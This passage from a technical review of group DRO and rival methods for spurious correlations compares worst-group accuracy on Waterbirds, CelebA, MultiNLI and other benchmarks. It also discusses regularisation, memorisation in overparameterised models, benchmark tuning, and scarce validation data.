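| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
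| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods classified nearly every training example correctly in every group. ERM's average test accuracy was also high, at 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI. But its CelebA model was right on only 41.1% of test photographs from its worst group. The model had fitted that rare group in training, so the failure was entirely one of generalisation.

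Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy under these settings. This is true for CelebA and nearly true for MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds their table shows 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% without it. Standard errors elsewhere in the paper suggest that the worst group has roughly 640 test photographs, so the random choice of test photographs could explain a difference of about 5 points but not 17. The difference may come from variation between training runs, or group DRO may have reached a better model, since two models can both fit the training set perfectly and still disagree about new photographs.

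### Why regularisation matters for the worst group

Regularisation is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried an ℓ2 penalty and early stopping. An ℓ2 penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the training loss, which keeps the parameters small. The standard value for ResNet50 is λ = 0.0001, and they raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping ends training before the model fits the training data completely. The standard runs made 300 passes through the data for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 20 for BERT. With early stopping, they trained the image models for one pass and BERT for three.

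The choice of objective matters once a model can't fit all the training data. Under the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.7%, or 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The other 36 are less than 1% of the training set, so misclassifying them adds very little to the average loss. Group DRO had to keep the loss low on these photographs too, and its worst-group test accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ERM.

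Worst-group test error is the worst group's training error plus a generalisation gap, the extra error on new data. Under standard training on Waterbirds, ERM's 40% worst-group test error comes entirely from the gap. Under the strong penalty, ERM's error is 79%, of which about 64 points are training error and 14 are the gap, while group DRO has 2.5 points of training error and a gap of 13. Both regularisation and group DRO are needed, because regularisation reduces the gap and group DRO keeps the rare group's training error low.

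With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 points below ERM's. The kind of regularisation mattered, since stronger ℓ2 penalties gave no benefit for BERT on MultiNLI, while early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy there from 66.4% to 77.7%.

There may be another reason the penalty made ERM so much worse. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression with an ℓ2 penalty, where the target depends only on a core feature but a spurious feature is correlated with that core feature. They prove that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature.

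An example with two numerical inputs shows why. Suppose each has variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the target equals the core feature. With unlimited data and no penalty, regression puts weight 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours splitting the weight between them, because the inputs are nearly interchangeable and two medium-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. With λ = 0.1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.23, and with λ = 1 they are 0.37 and 0.28. This theory is about ERM with squared loss, so it is only suggestive for an image classifier, but it is consistent with the fall in ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

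### Correcting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The smallest group's test accuracy was 84.6%, so the model must still have classified all 56 of that group's training photographs correctly. Plain group DRO can't account for this gap because it compares training losses.

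Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's loss and minimised

max over g of ( L̂_g(θ) + C/√n_g ),

where L̂_g(θ) is the training loss on group g and C is a constant that the user chooses. The form comes from the theory for a fixed dataset, in which the gap shrinks as 1/√n_g. With C = 2, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The two groups then count as equally bad when the small one has a training loss 0.23 lower.

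On Waterbirds the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. With C = 4 the method overcorrected on Waterbirds, improving the small groups at the expense of the large ones. The best C depends on the data, and Sagawa and colleagues chose it by accuracy on a validation set. They took the form of the correction from the bound, but because they tuned C this way, the bound doesn't guarantee the result.

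The same correction would have no effect in ERM, because the added terms average to a constant, and adding a constant to an objective doesn't change which model minimises it.

### Would fixed weights do as well?

Group DRO changes the group weights throughout training. Upweighting is a simpler method that fixes them in advance, usually so that every group counts equally. Changing the weights during training might seem unnecessary if some set of fixed weights always led to the same model as group DRO.

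For convex losses, suitable weights exist because, under mild conditions, the minimum and maximum in the group DRO objective can be swapped without changing its value. There is then a best model θ* and a worst mixture q* such that θ* minimises the average loss under q*, and q* maximises the average loss of θ*. In the earlier example with two clients, q* puts all the weight on the client whose labels are coin flips.

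So choosing the right weights requires already having solved the worst-group problem, and even the right weights may not be enough. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, with loss θ on one group and 1 − θ on the other. The worst-group loss is lowest at θ = 1/2. With equal weights, the average loss is 1/2 for every θ, so training could end anywhere. With any other weights, training ends at θ = 0 or θ = 1, where the worst-group loss is 1.

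If the losses aren't convex, there may be no weights for which weighted training finds the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points, in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6 but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1. The same happens with three candidate models whose losses on the two points are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). Whatever the weights, the middle model has a weighted loss of 0.6 and at least one of the outer models has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never picks the middle one.

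The researchers tuned the ℓ2 penalty and stopping time for all three methods, and for group DRO they also tuned the size adjustment. The table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracies, with the standard errors due to the limited number of test examples in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
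| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the image datasets, upweighting achieves most of group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO's lead over upweighting is about two standard errors of the difference on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA, so neither lead is decisive. On MultiNLI the lead is about six standard errors, and upweighting did no better than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting emphasised the rare group too much, which hurt performance on the others. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

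### Larger models and smaller datasets

If the problem is that networks can fit all their training data, larger networks should make it worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by varying model size while keeping regularisation fixed. They used upweighting instead of group DRO because upweighting is easier to analyse.

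Among image networks of different widths trained on CelebA, the narrowest had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%, although the average test error fell. The Waterbirds experiment used linear classifiers trained on random combinations of features from a fixed image network. The best classifier used 90 combinations and had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while those large enough to fit all the training data had 42.4% at best.

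They argue that a model which has to fit every example tends towards the solution that requires the least memorising. Suppose the background predicts the right label in 900 of 1,000 photographs and the wrong one in the other 100. A model that relies on the background has to memorise those 100 exceptions. If the bird is hard to make out and predictions based on it are wrong 16% of the time, a model that relies on the bird has to memorise about 160. A large model therefore ends up relying on the background, and it fails on new photographs of the rare group. A small model can't memorise the 100 exceptions, and upweighting makes errors on them add more to the loss, so it has to rely on the bird.

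In simulations with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, the largest models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Larger size no longer increased this error when the groups were equally large, or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes the same process during training. A model first learns the spurious feature. Its remaining errors on the minority examples then push it towards the core feature, unless it can fit those examples one by one by memorising their individual quirks. In that case, no errors remain to push it further.

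Sagawa and Raghunathan's group also prove a version of this for linear classifiers with many noise features, which the model can use to memorise training examples. A sufficiently large model then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, whereas a model without noise features stays below 1/4 in a comparable case. The theorem requires the majority to make up at least 99.95% of the data and the minority to have at least 100 examples, so it applies only to datasets of 200,000 or more. In Waterbirds, the majority makes up only about 95%. The theorem therefore proves that the mechanism is possible, but the evidence that it operates in ordinary datasets comes from the simulations and the image experiments.

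If this account is right, discarding data should also help. If the 1,000 photographs are cut to 100 from the majority and 100 from the minority, a model that relies on the background must still memorise 100 photographs, but one that relies on the bird now has to memorise only about 32. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with upweighting on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With balanced subsets, larger models did better on the worst group, reversing the earlier trend.

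Upweighting and subsampling both give each group the same total weight, but they have different effects on a model that fits every training example, because only subsampling reduces the number of majority examples to fit.

### When the weights have no effect

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that, for large linear models and under certain conditions, ERM, upweighting and group DRO all end at the same model. The result covers every method that gives the training samples weights and follows the gradient of the weighted loss, whether the weights stay fixed or change during training.

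A small example shows why. Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at 0, and there are two training samples with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with target 1. Many models fit both samples, including (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). But under squared loss, each sample can only move the parameters along the direction of its own input, so training can only reach linear combinations of the two inputs. The only such combination that fits both samples is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). If one sample gets nine times the weight of the other, the parameters take a different path during training but still end at this model.

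The general result for squared loss needs several assumptions:

- The model is linear, or a fully connected network that is wide enough to behave almost like a linear model.
- The samples' inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as samples. (For a network, the condition applies to the gradients of its output at the start of training.)
- Each sample's weight settles at a value above zero.
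- The learning rate is small, and training goes on indefinitely.

For wide networks, the two models' outputs differ by at most the order of 1/(width)^(1/4). An ℓ2 penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to keep the training loss well above zero. If the final training loss is below ε, the penalised model's outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of √ε.

Classification is different because the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing. Zhai and colleagues show that the parameters of a linear classifier converge in direction to those of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the training points as far as possible from the boundary, and that the weights on the examples again make no difference. They can't extend this result to wide networks trained without a regularisation penalty, because the parameters grow so large that the linear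 approximation fails. The 17-point difference between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds therefore doesn't contradict their theorems.

One experiment tested the squared-loss result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, upweighting and group DRO all learned the same parameters. The same happened with a weak penalty of 0.1, but with a penalty of 10 the three methods gave different models. This matches the effect of strong penalties on Waterbirds and CelebA.

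The paper's title is broader than its theorems. The theorems assume endless training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that group DRO can beat ERM on some easy tasks if training stops early. They add that early stopping hasn't produced significant gains in real applications. Under their theorem, the final model depends on both the training samples and the starting point, so a better starting point, such as a network pretrained on a large dataset, can also lead to a better model.

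### Signs of memorisation inside the network

Later work has looked for memorised minority examples inside the network. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then switched off a few of the channels (units that each respond to one kind of pattern) that mattered most for each group's loss. Switching off two or three changed a minority group's training accuracy by up to 12 points, but a majority group's by at most about 2. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if these channels had stored particular training photographs.

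The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because this network had not fitted the minority groups. In training it classified 48% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with 36% and 57% on the test set. Most of its test error on these groups was already present in training. The 12-point drop for landbirds on water corresponds to 22 of 184 photographs.

*FairDropout* (2025) also reports a large generalisation gap for the minority group and finds that it takes fewer neurons to flip the prediction for a minority example. Removing the neurons that matter most for individual minority examples lowers worst-group training accuracy less than removing those that matter for other examples. This is also consistent with memorisation, because a neuron that has stored one photograph should have little effect on predictions for the others. Neither study shows how much of the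 gap would disappear if the network had memorised nothing.

### Do the findings hold for pretrained models?

Larger models are not always worse for rare groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many sizes with plain ERM until the networks fitted the training data. Larger models were never clearly worse on the worst group. Among pretrained models, the larger ones were better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while models trained from scratch performed about the same regardless of size.

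This is compatible with the 2020 results, in which upweighted models did well on the rare group when they were small but lost that advantage when they were large. ERM models did badly on the rare group at every size, so they had less room to get worse. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown and group DRO when they are known.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned newer image models and BERT, with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. They balanced the classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds, without using the groups. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points for models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points for models that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better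 or did worse.

LaBonte and colleagues saw the older pattern again when they drew examples from the rare class more often, or gave them more weight, on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Worst-group accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. They think the models overfitted the small group in the rare class, such as the blond men in CelebA, and note that well-timed early stopping seems to prevent this. They trained for about three times as long as usual on CelebA, so a typical run might stop before the worst of the collapse.

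Removing data doesn't always help either. Cutting the landbirds in Waterbirds to match the number of waterbirds also cut the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. Subsampling succeeded in 2020 because it balanced the groups, which requires knowing each example's group.

Some evidence suggests that regularisation still matters for language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using a method related to group DRO that gives more weight to groups that remain hard. Increasing the weight decay, a form of regularisation close to the ℓ2 penalty, from 0.01 to 0.1 brought the groups' validation losses closer together and helped on hard groups. This supports the 2019 finding, but it compares only two settings on one fairly small model, so it doesn't show how far the finding extends.

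The result is clearer for models of tabular data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning a pretrained model on five datasets. When almost all the parameters were trainable, switching from ERM to a robust objective raised the average worst-group accuracy from 48.0% to 69.0%. When only 0.016% were trainable, the same switch raised it from 47.3% to 72.6%.

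Which parameters are trainable seems to matter more than how many. Another small adapter, with at most 0.155% of the parameters, reached only 66.6%, less than training the whole model, which is evidence against the idea that having fewer trainable parameters works as regularisation here. The gain of 21 points for the whole model also shows that a network's large size does not by itself prevent robust training.

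### What a dataset with a built-in shortcut can show

In these experiments the researchers know the spurious attribute, and for Waterbirds they also chose how often it fails to match the label. This control makes the experiments good tests of a mechanism. If the network, data and groups stay the same and only the penalty changes, any change in worst-group accuracy must come from the penalty or from chance. But we can't use these experiments to estimate how often networks fail this way outside the laboratory, because researchers chose or built the datasets to have the problem. That would require a sample of real tasks not selected for their shortcuts.

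The original tests also had unusually good validation data. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group validation accuracy, and in the Waterbirds validation set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They note that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. A validation set of about 1,200 photographs with the same mix as the training data would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so one photograph would change that group's accuracy by 7 points, which is more than the effect of the size adjustment.

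Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made their validation data as scarce and skewed as their training data, to resemble conditions in medicine. Choosing models and settings then became unreliable. Methods that use explanations of the model's predictions generally did better than group DRO and the other standard method they tested. However, they applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, which is not how people normally use it.

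Group DRO can help even when the groups it is given are not exactly the right ones. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender and gave group DRO five other attributes, including whether the person wears lipstick. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used gender and 37.8% for ERM. This worked because wearing lipstick is closely related to gender. A user who doesn't know what the shortcut is may not have such a substitute.

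A good result on Waterbirds is also weak evidence that a method can handle changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mix of species within the minority group of the Waterbirds test data. Worst-group accuracy then drops noticeably for most existing methods, and by about 35% for one that had been slightly ahead on the original data.

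## Benchmark comparisons: group DRO against simpler methods

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and fixed upweighting on three datasets. Later comparisons cover more datasets and add methods that are simpler to run or need fewer group labels. Three of these methods recur: balanced sampling, retraining the last layer, and training twice.

### How the rivals work and which labels they need

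Group-balanced sampling picks each training example by choosing a group uniformly at random and then an example from that group. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land comes up about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. With m groups, each group gets a weight of 1/m on average, so the method minimises the mean of the group losses, while group DRO minimises their maximum. Both methods need a group label for every training example. Idrissi and coauthors argued for group-balanced sampling in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022).

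Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and coauthors, takes a network trained in the ordinary way and refits only its last layer, on a small dataset with groups of equal size. The assumption is that the network has already learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds, and that only the last layer relies too much on the background. Only the small dataset needs group labels, and it should preferably not overlap with the training data. Delzer and Bender report that in the original experiments, a set a quarter the size of the training data was enough to match methods like group DRO. But the smallest group limits the size of all the others, so with four groups and only eight examples of the rarest, DFR has 32 examples to use.

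Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and coauthors published in 2021, needs no group labels for training. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples that the first got wrong. If the first model relies on the background, most of its mistakes will be birds against the wrong background. The first model's training has to stop before it fits all the training data, because then there would be no mistakes to give extra weight. Mislabelled examples are also a problem, because they end up among the mistakes and get extra weight too. Users normally choose the stopping time and the extra weight with a validation set that has group labels, so JTT reduces the need for these labels but doesn't remove it.

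### The early large comparisons

WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh and coauthors published in 2021, was an early attempt to compare methods on equal terms. It evaluated four methods on five datasets, according to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Delzer and Bender list it among several benchmarks with mixed results, in some of which ERM did as well as the specialised methods or better. WILDS also covers domain generalisation, where the worst-group guarantee doesn't apply because the test data comes from sources with no training data, such as new hospitals.

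Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data and training over 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random choices of settings, picked the one that did best on validation data, and reran it with three random seeds. They did this under three assumptions: the groups are known in both the training and validation data, only in the validation data, or in neither.

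Their main results are for the case where the groups are unknown throughout, so methods that need groups use the classes instead. The "GroupDRO" in the main table therefore minimises the loss on the worst class, and its scores are weak evidence of how group DRO performs with real groups.

The benchmark sorts shifts into four types:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with the label in training but not in testing, as in Waterbirds and CelebA.
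- With attribute imbalance, some values of an attribute are much rarer in training than in testing.
- With class imbalance, the same is true of some labels.
- Attribute generalisation means that the test data has attribute values that never occur in training.

Real datasets often combine several types, so Yang and colleagues measured how strong each is. For spurious correlations they used the normalised mutual information between attribute and label, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. They then assigned each dataset to its dominant type.

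Without group labels, the algorithms consistently beat ERM on spurious correlations and class imbalance. They improved little on ERM for attribute imbalance and did worse than ERM on attribute generalisation. To find out why, Yang and colleagues split the network into its feature-extracting layers and the classifier on top, and balanced the data for one part at a time. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

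| Dominant type of shift | Balanced data for the classifier | Balanced data for the features |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This supports DFR's assumption about the last layer for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but not for the other types. The failure on attribute generalisation is unsurprising, since a group without training examples can't be given more weight.

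Averaged over all 12 datasets, the class-based version of group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for ERM. However, 60% of this gain came from one dataset of chest X-rays, CheXpert, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. This version did worse than ERM on five of the 12 datasets. JTT averaged 60.1%, barely above ERM.

DFR had the highest average, 66.2%, but its lead over the class-based group DRO shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5 without Waterbirds. DFR scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, while methods that don't retrain the classifier scored at most 77.5%. DFR probably does so well there because the backgrounds are balanced in the validation set. If DFR refits the last layer on this set, balancing the classes also balances the groups, so DFR gets much of the benefit of group labels without being given any.

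### The same methods with group labels

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new method and compares it with many older ones. It takes most of its figures for the older methods from the 2023 benchmark, this time for the case where the groups are known in both training and validation data. The table shows some of these figures, as worst-group accuracies in per cent. Fixed group weights are the same as upweighting. The averages are simple means of the five columns.

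| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| JTT | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.6 | 64.3 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| Balanced sampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 79.3 |
| Fixed group weights | 86.9 | 89.7 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 80.7 |
| DFR | 91.0 | 90.4 | 85.4 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 80.0 |

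(Park and colleagues list fixed weights among the methods that use no group labels. But the classes in one of their own datasets, ColorMNIST, are almost equally large, so class weights would change almost nothing, and yet the method raised worst-group accuracy there from 30.9% to 73.4%. It must have used the groups.)

Having group labels mattered far more than how a method used them. On average, the four methods that use the labels directly scored within two points of each other and at least about 10 points above ERM, while JTT improved on ERM by much less.

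The ranking changes from dataset to dataset. On MultiNLI, group DRO leads balanced sampling by 3.7 points and fixed weights and DFR by about 7, and it was also well ahead of upweighting in the 2019 experiments. On CivilComments, balanced sampling leads group DRO by 2.7 points.

The MultiNLI result also qualifies the finding that the algorithms hardly helped with attribute imbalance, the category in which Yang and colleagues put MultiNLI. With group labels, group DRO beat ERM on this dataset by 9 points, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to the missing labels.

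DFR's lead on Waterbirds may reflect extra data as much as a better method. Waterbirds make up about 23% of the training set. If they make up a similar share of the 1,199 validation photographs, and half of those waterbirds are on land, the validation set has nearly 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. A method that fits its last layer to the validation set would then have more than twice as many examples of the rare group to learn from.

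### How tuning and small test groups affect the ranking

Group DRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is surprisingly low, given that Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4% on the same dataset. Park and colleagues say their search follows the 2023 benchmark. For group DRO on images, they list the learning rate, the batch size and the step size of the group weights as the settings searched. They don't list the strength of the ℓ2 penalty or the adjustment for group size, which together had raised the 2019 result to over 90%. This omission may explain why the benchmark's figure is so close to the 76.9% from standard settings, but it can't be the whole explanation, since fixed weights reached 86.9% in the same benchmark.

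The choice of baseline can make a new method look much better than it is. Park and colleagues' method, SCER, adds a penalty to group DRO that discourages the classifier from using features that differ between groups of the same class. In their main table, SCER scores 91.2% on Waterbirds, 12.6 points above group DRO. In the appendix, they compare it with an early-stopped version of group DRO, using figures copied from a 2022 paper by Izmailov and coauthors. SCER then scores 91.7% on Waterbirds and group DRO 90.7%, so the lead shrinks to one point. The lead is 1.3 points on CelebA and 4.4 on MultiNLI. The appendix comparison is the better guide, though Park and colleagues are still comparing their own results for their own method with figures from another paper.

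The worst group in the Waterbirds test set has only about 640 photographs, so a one-point lead amounts to six or seven of them. The problem is worse on CelebA, where the standard errors in the 2019 paper imply that the test set has about 180 photographs of blond men. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for that group is 2.2 points. DFR, fixed weights and group DRO are within 1.4 points of one another on CelebA, a difference of two or three photographs.

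The error margins in these papers usually don't account for this problem. They give the spread over three random seeds, such as ±0.1 for DFR on CelebA, but the models from all three seeds are tested on the same photographs. If the 180 photographs happen to be easy for DFR, all three scores will be too high. Some of this luck cancels out when two methods are compared on the same photographs, because both will fail on the hardest ones, but how much depends on how similar their mistakes are.

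### Choosing a model without group labels

All these methods require choosing hyperparameters and when to stop training, and the criterion for these choices can matter more than the method. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Idrissi and coauthors reporting that worst-group accuracy can fall by over 20 points when the model is chosen for the highest average validation accuracy.

Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules that use no group labels, measuring how far each rule's model fell short of the best worst-group accuracy in the same training run. On six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy left an average shortfall of 15.0 points, with 30.9 on CheXpert. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class was highest left an average shortfall of only 1.8 points, although it was 5.0 on CelebA. This is an easy improvement for anyone without group labels, because it needs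 only class labels, which are always available. It should work best where the worst group belongs to a class on which the model does badly overall. If a model does equally well on both classes but fails on a small group within each, worst-class accuracy will barely reflect the failure.

Selecting for the worst group can also make a model worse in other ways. Yang and colleagues found that, on some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right). Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model finds 70 of them with 50 false alarms. Its accuracy is 70% on the ill and 94% on the healthy, and 58% of its alarms are right. A more sensitive model finds 90 with 200 false alarms. Its accuracy on the worse class, now the healthy, is 78%, but only 31% of its alarms are right, so a hospital could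 reasonably prefer either model.

### Eight training examples per rare group

Most of the standard datasets have at least a few hundred examples of every group, and good validation data. The April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender tests methods without either advantage. It covers five image tasks in nine versions. Eight of the versions have 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group. Every class has a minority group in the symmetric versions, but only one class does in the asymmetric versions. The ninth version, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, keeps its natural proportions. Every method was used to correct the same network, which had been trained from scratch with ERM.

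The table shows worst-group test accuracies in per cent, with the true group labels for DFR and group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| CelebA smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| CelebA smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| CelebA blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| CelebA blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
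| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO did better than DFR on seven of the nine, and the averages were 48% for group DRO, 36% for DFR and 22% for ERM. On accuracy averaged over the groups, which Delzer and Bender used to select models, group DRO beat DFR on only five and lost on four. Group DRO also took several hundred passes through the data, sometimes over a thousand, while DFR typically took a few.

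The setup put both DFR and group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR had no separate data, so it refitted the last layer on 32 of the original training images. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, which left almost no loss to reduce. The exception was Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network's starting accuracy on them was 81.6%. DFR had the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods on that dataset. Group DRO also started from a network that had already fitted nearly all the training data on most of the datasets, so the results don't show how well it works when used from the start of training.

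The best method overall was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which averaged 63%. It alters training images until the network's answer changes, asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed too, and retrains the network on the images where it hasn't. The teacher stands in for a human expert. In these experiments it was a model trained on a balanced version of the data, which gave the method help that the others didn't have. The method also comes from earlier work by Bender and coauthors, so an independent test would be useful.

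With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A search through many settings will then favour models that score well by chance, as training does when a group is small. If 20 models are each right on 30% of a group and their mistakes are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both images right.

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with group labels from a tool that automatically clusters images by which parts influenced the network. On the symmetric smiling task, the tool put 30 images in one of the minority groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% with these labels, compared with 4.8% with the correct ones. The wrong labels themselves are very unlikely to have helped, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to validation groups that contained only two images.

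### A test of scarcity with coloured digits

ColorMNIST makes it easier to separate the effects of a shortage of training data from those of a shortage of validation data. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each digit is red or green, and in training the colour agrees with the label in a set share of cases. Park and colleagues raise this share from 80% to 99% while keeping 30,000 training images. The validation set stays large and balanced, with 10,000 images and no link between colour and label. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can't get much above 75% accuracy.

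| Colour agrees with label | Images in smallest group | ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,002 | 30.9 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| 90% | 1,469 | 7.8 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| 95% | 731 | 10.1 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 99% | 138 | 8.5 | 45.4 | 38.7 |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy hardly changes until the smallest group falls below several hundred images, then drops sharply. Every row has the same total number of images and the validation data stays good, so the drop must come from the mix of groups in the training data. This agrees with the theory for a fixed dataset, in which the smallest group limits what a learner can achieve.

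Group DRO is 1.9 points short of 75% with 3,002 images. If the shortfall grew as 1/√n_g, it would be 2.7 points with 1,469 images, 3.9 with 731 and 8.9 with 138. The actual shortfalls are 2.3, 4.3 and 36.3. The first two are fairly close, but the last is about four times the prediction. The 1/√n_g rate comes from an upper bound, which need not match the error itself, and the network may switch from using shape to memorising the rare examples once there are few enough of them. With only four data points, it's hard to say more.

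A further experiment shows that the score doesn't depend only on the size of the smallest group. Park and colleagues left out one of the two groups whose colour goes against their label, but kept 3,000 images of the other. Group DRO then scored 44.1%, no worse than with 138 images in the smallest group, although the spread over seeds was 6.2 points. The network learns from those 3,000 images that colour can mislead, and apparently carries some of this over to the group it has never seen. At 99%, by contrast, both of these groups are tiny.

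SCER scored 56.0% at 99%, compared with group DRO's 38.7%. Since SCER is group DRO plus a penalty, this suggests that the same 138 images can support a better model if training uses the relationships between groups. But this result again comes from the paper that introduced the method. Training is also unstable with so few images, as balanced sampling's 10-point spread over three seeds shows.

### What a tie with balancing means

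If group DRO and balanced sampling get the same worst-group accuracy on a dataset, the worst-group objective may add nothing there in practice, and balancing is then the sensible choice because it is simpler and has fewer settings. But this result doesn't show that the objective adds nothing in general.

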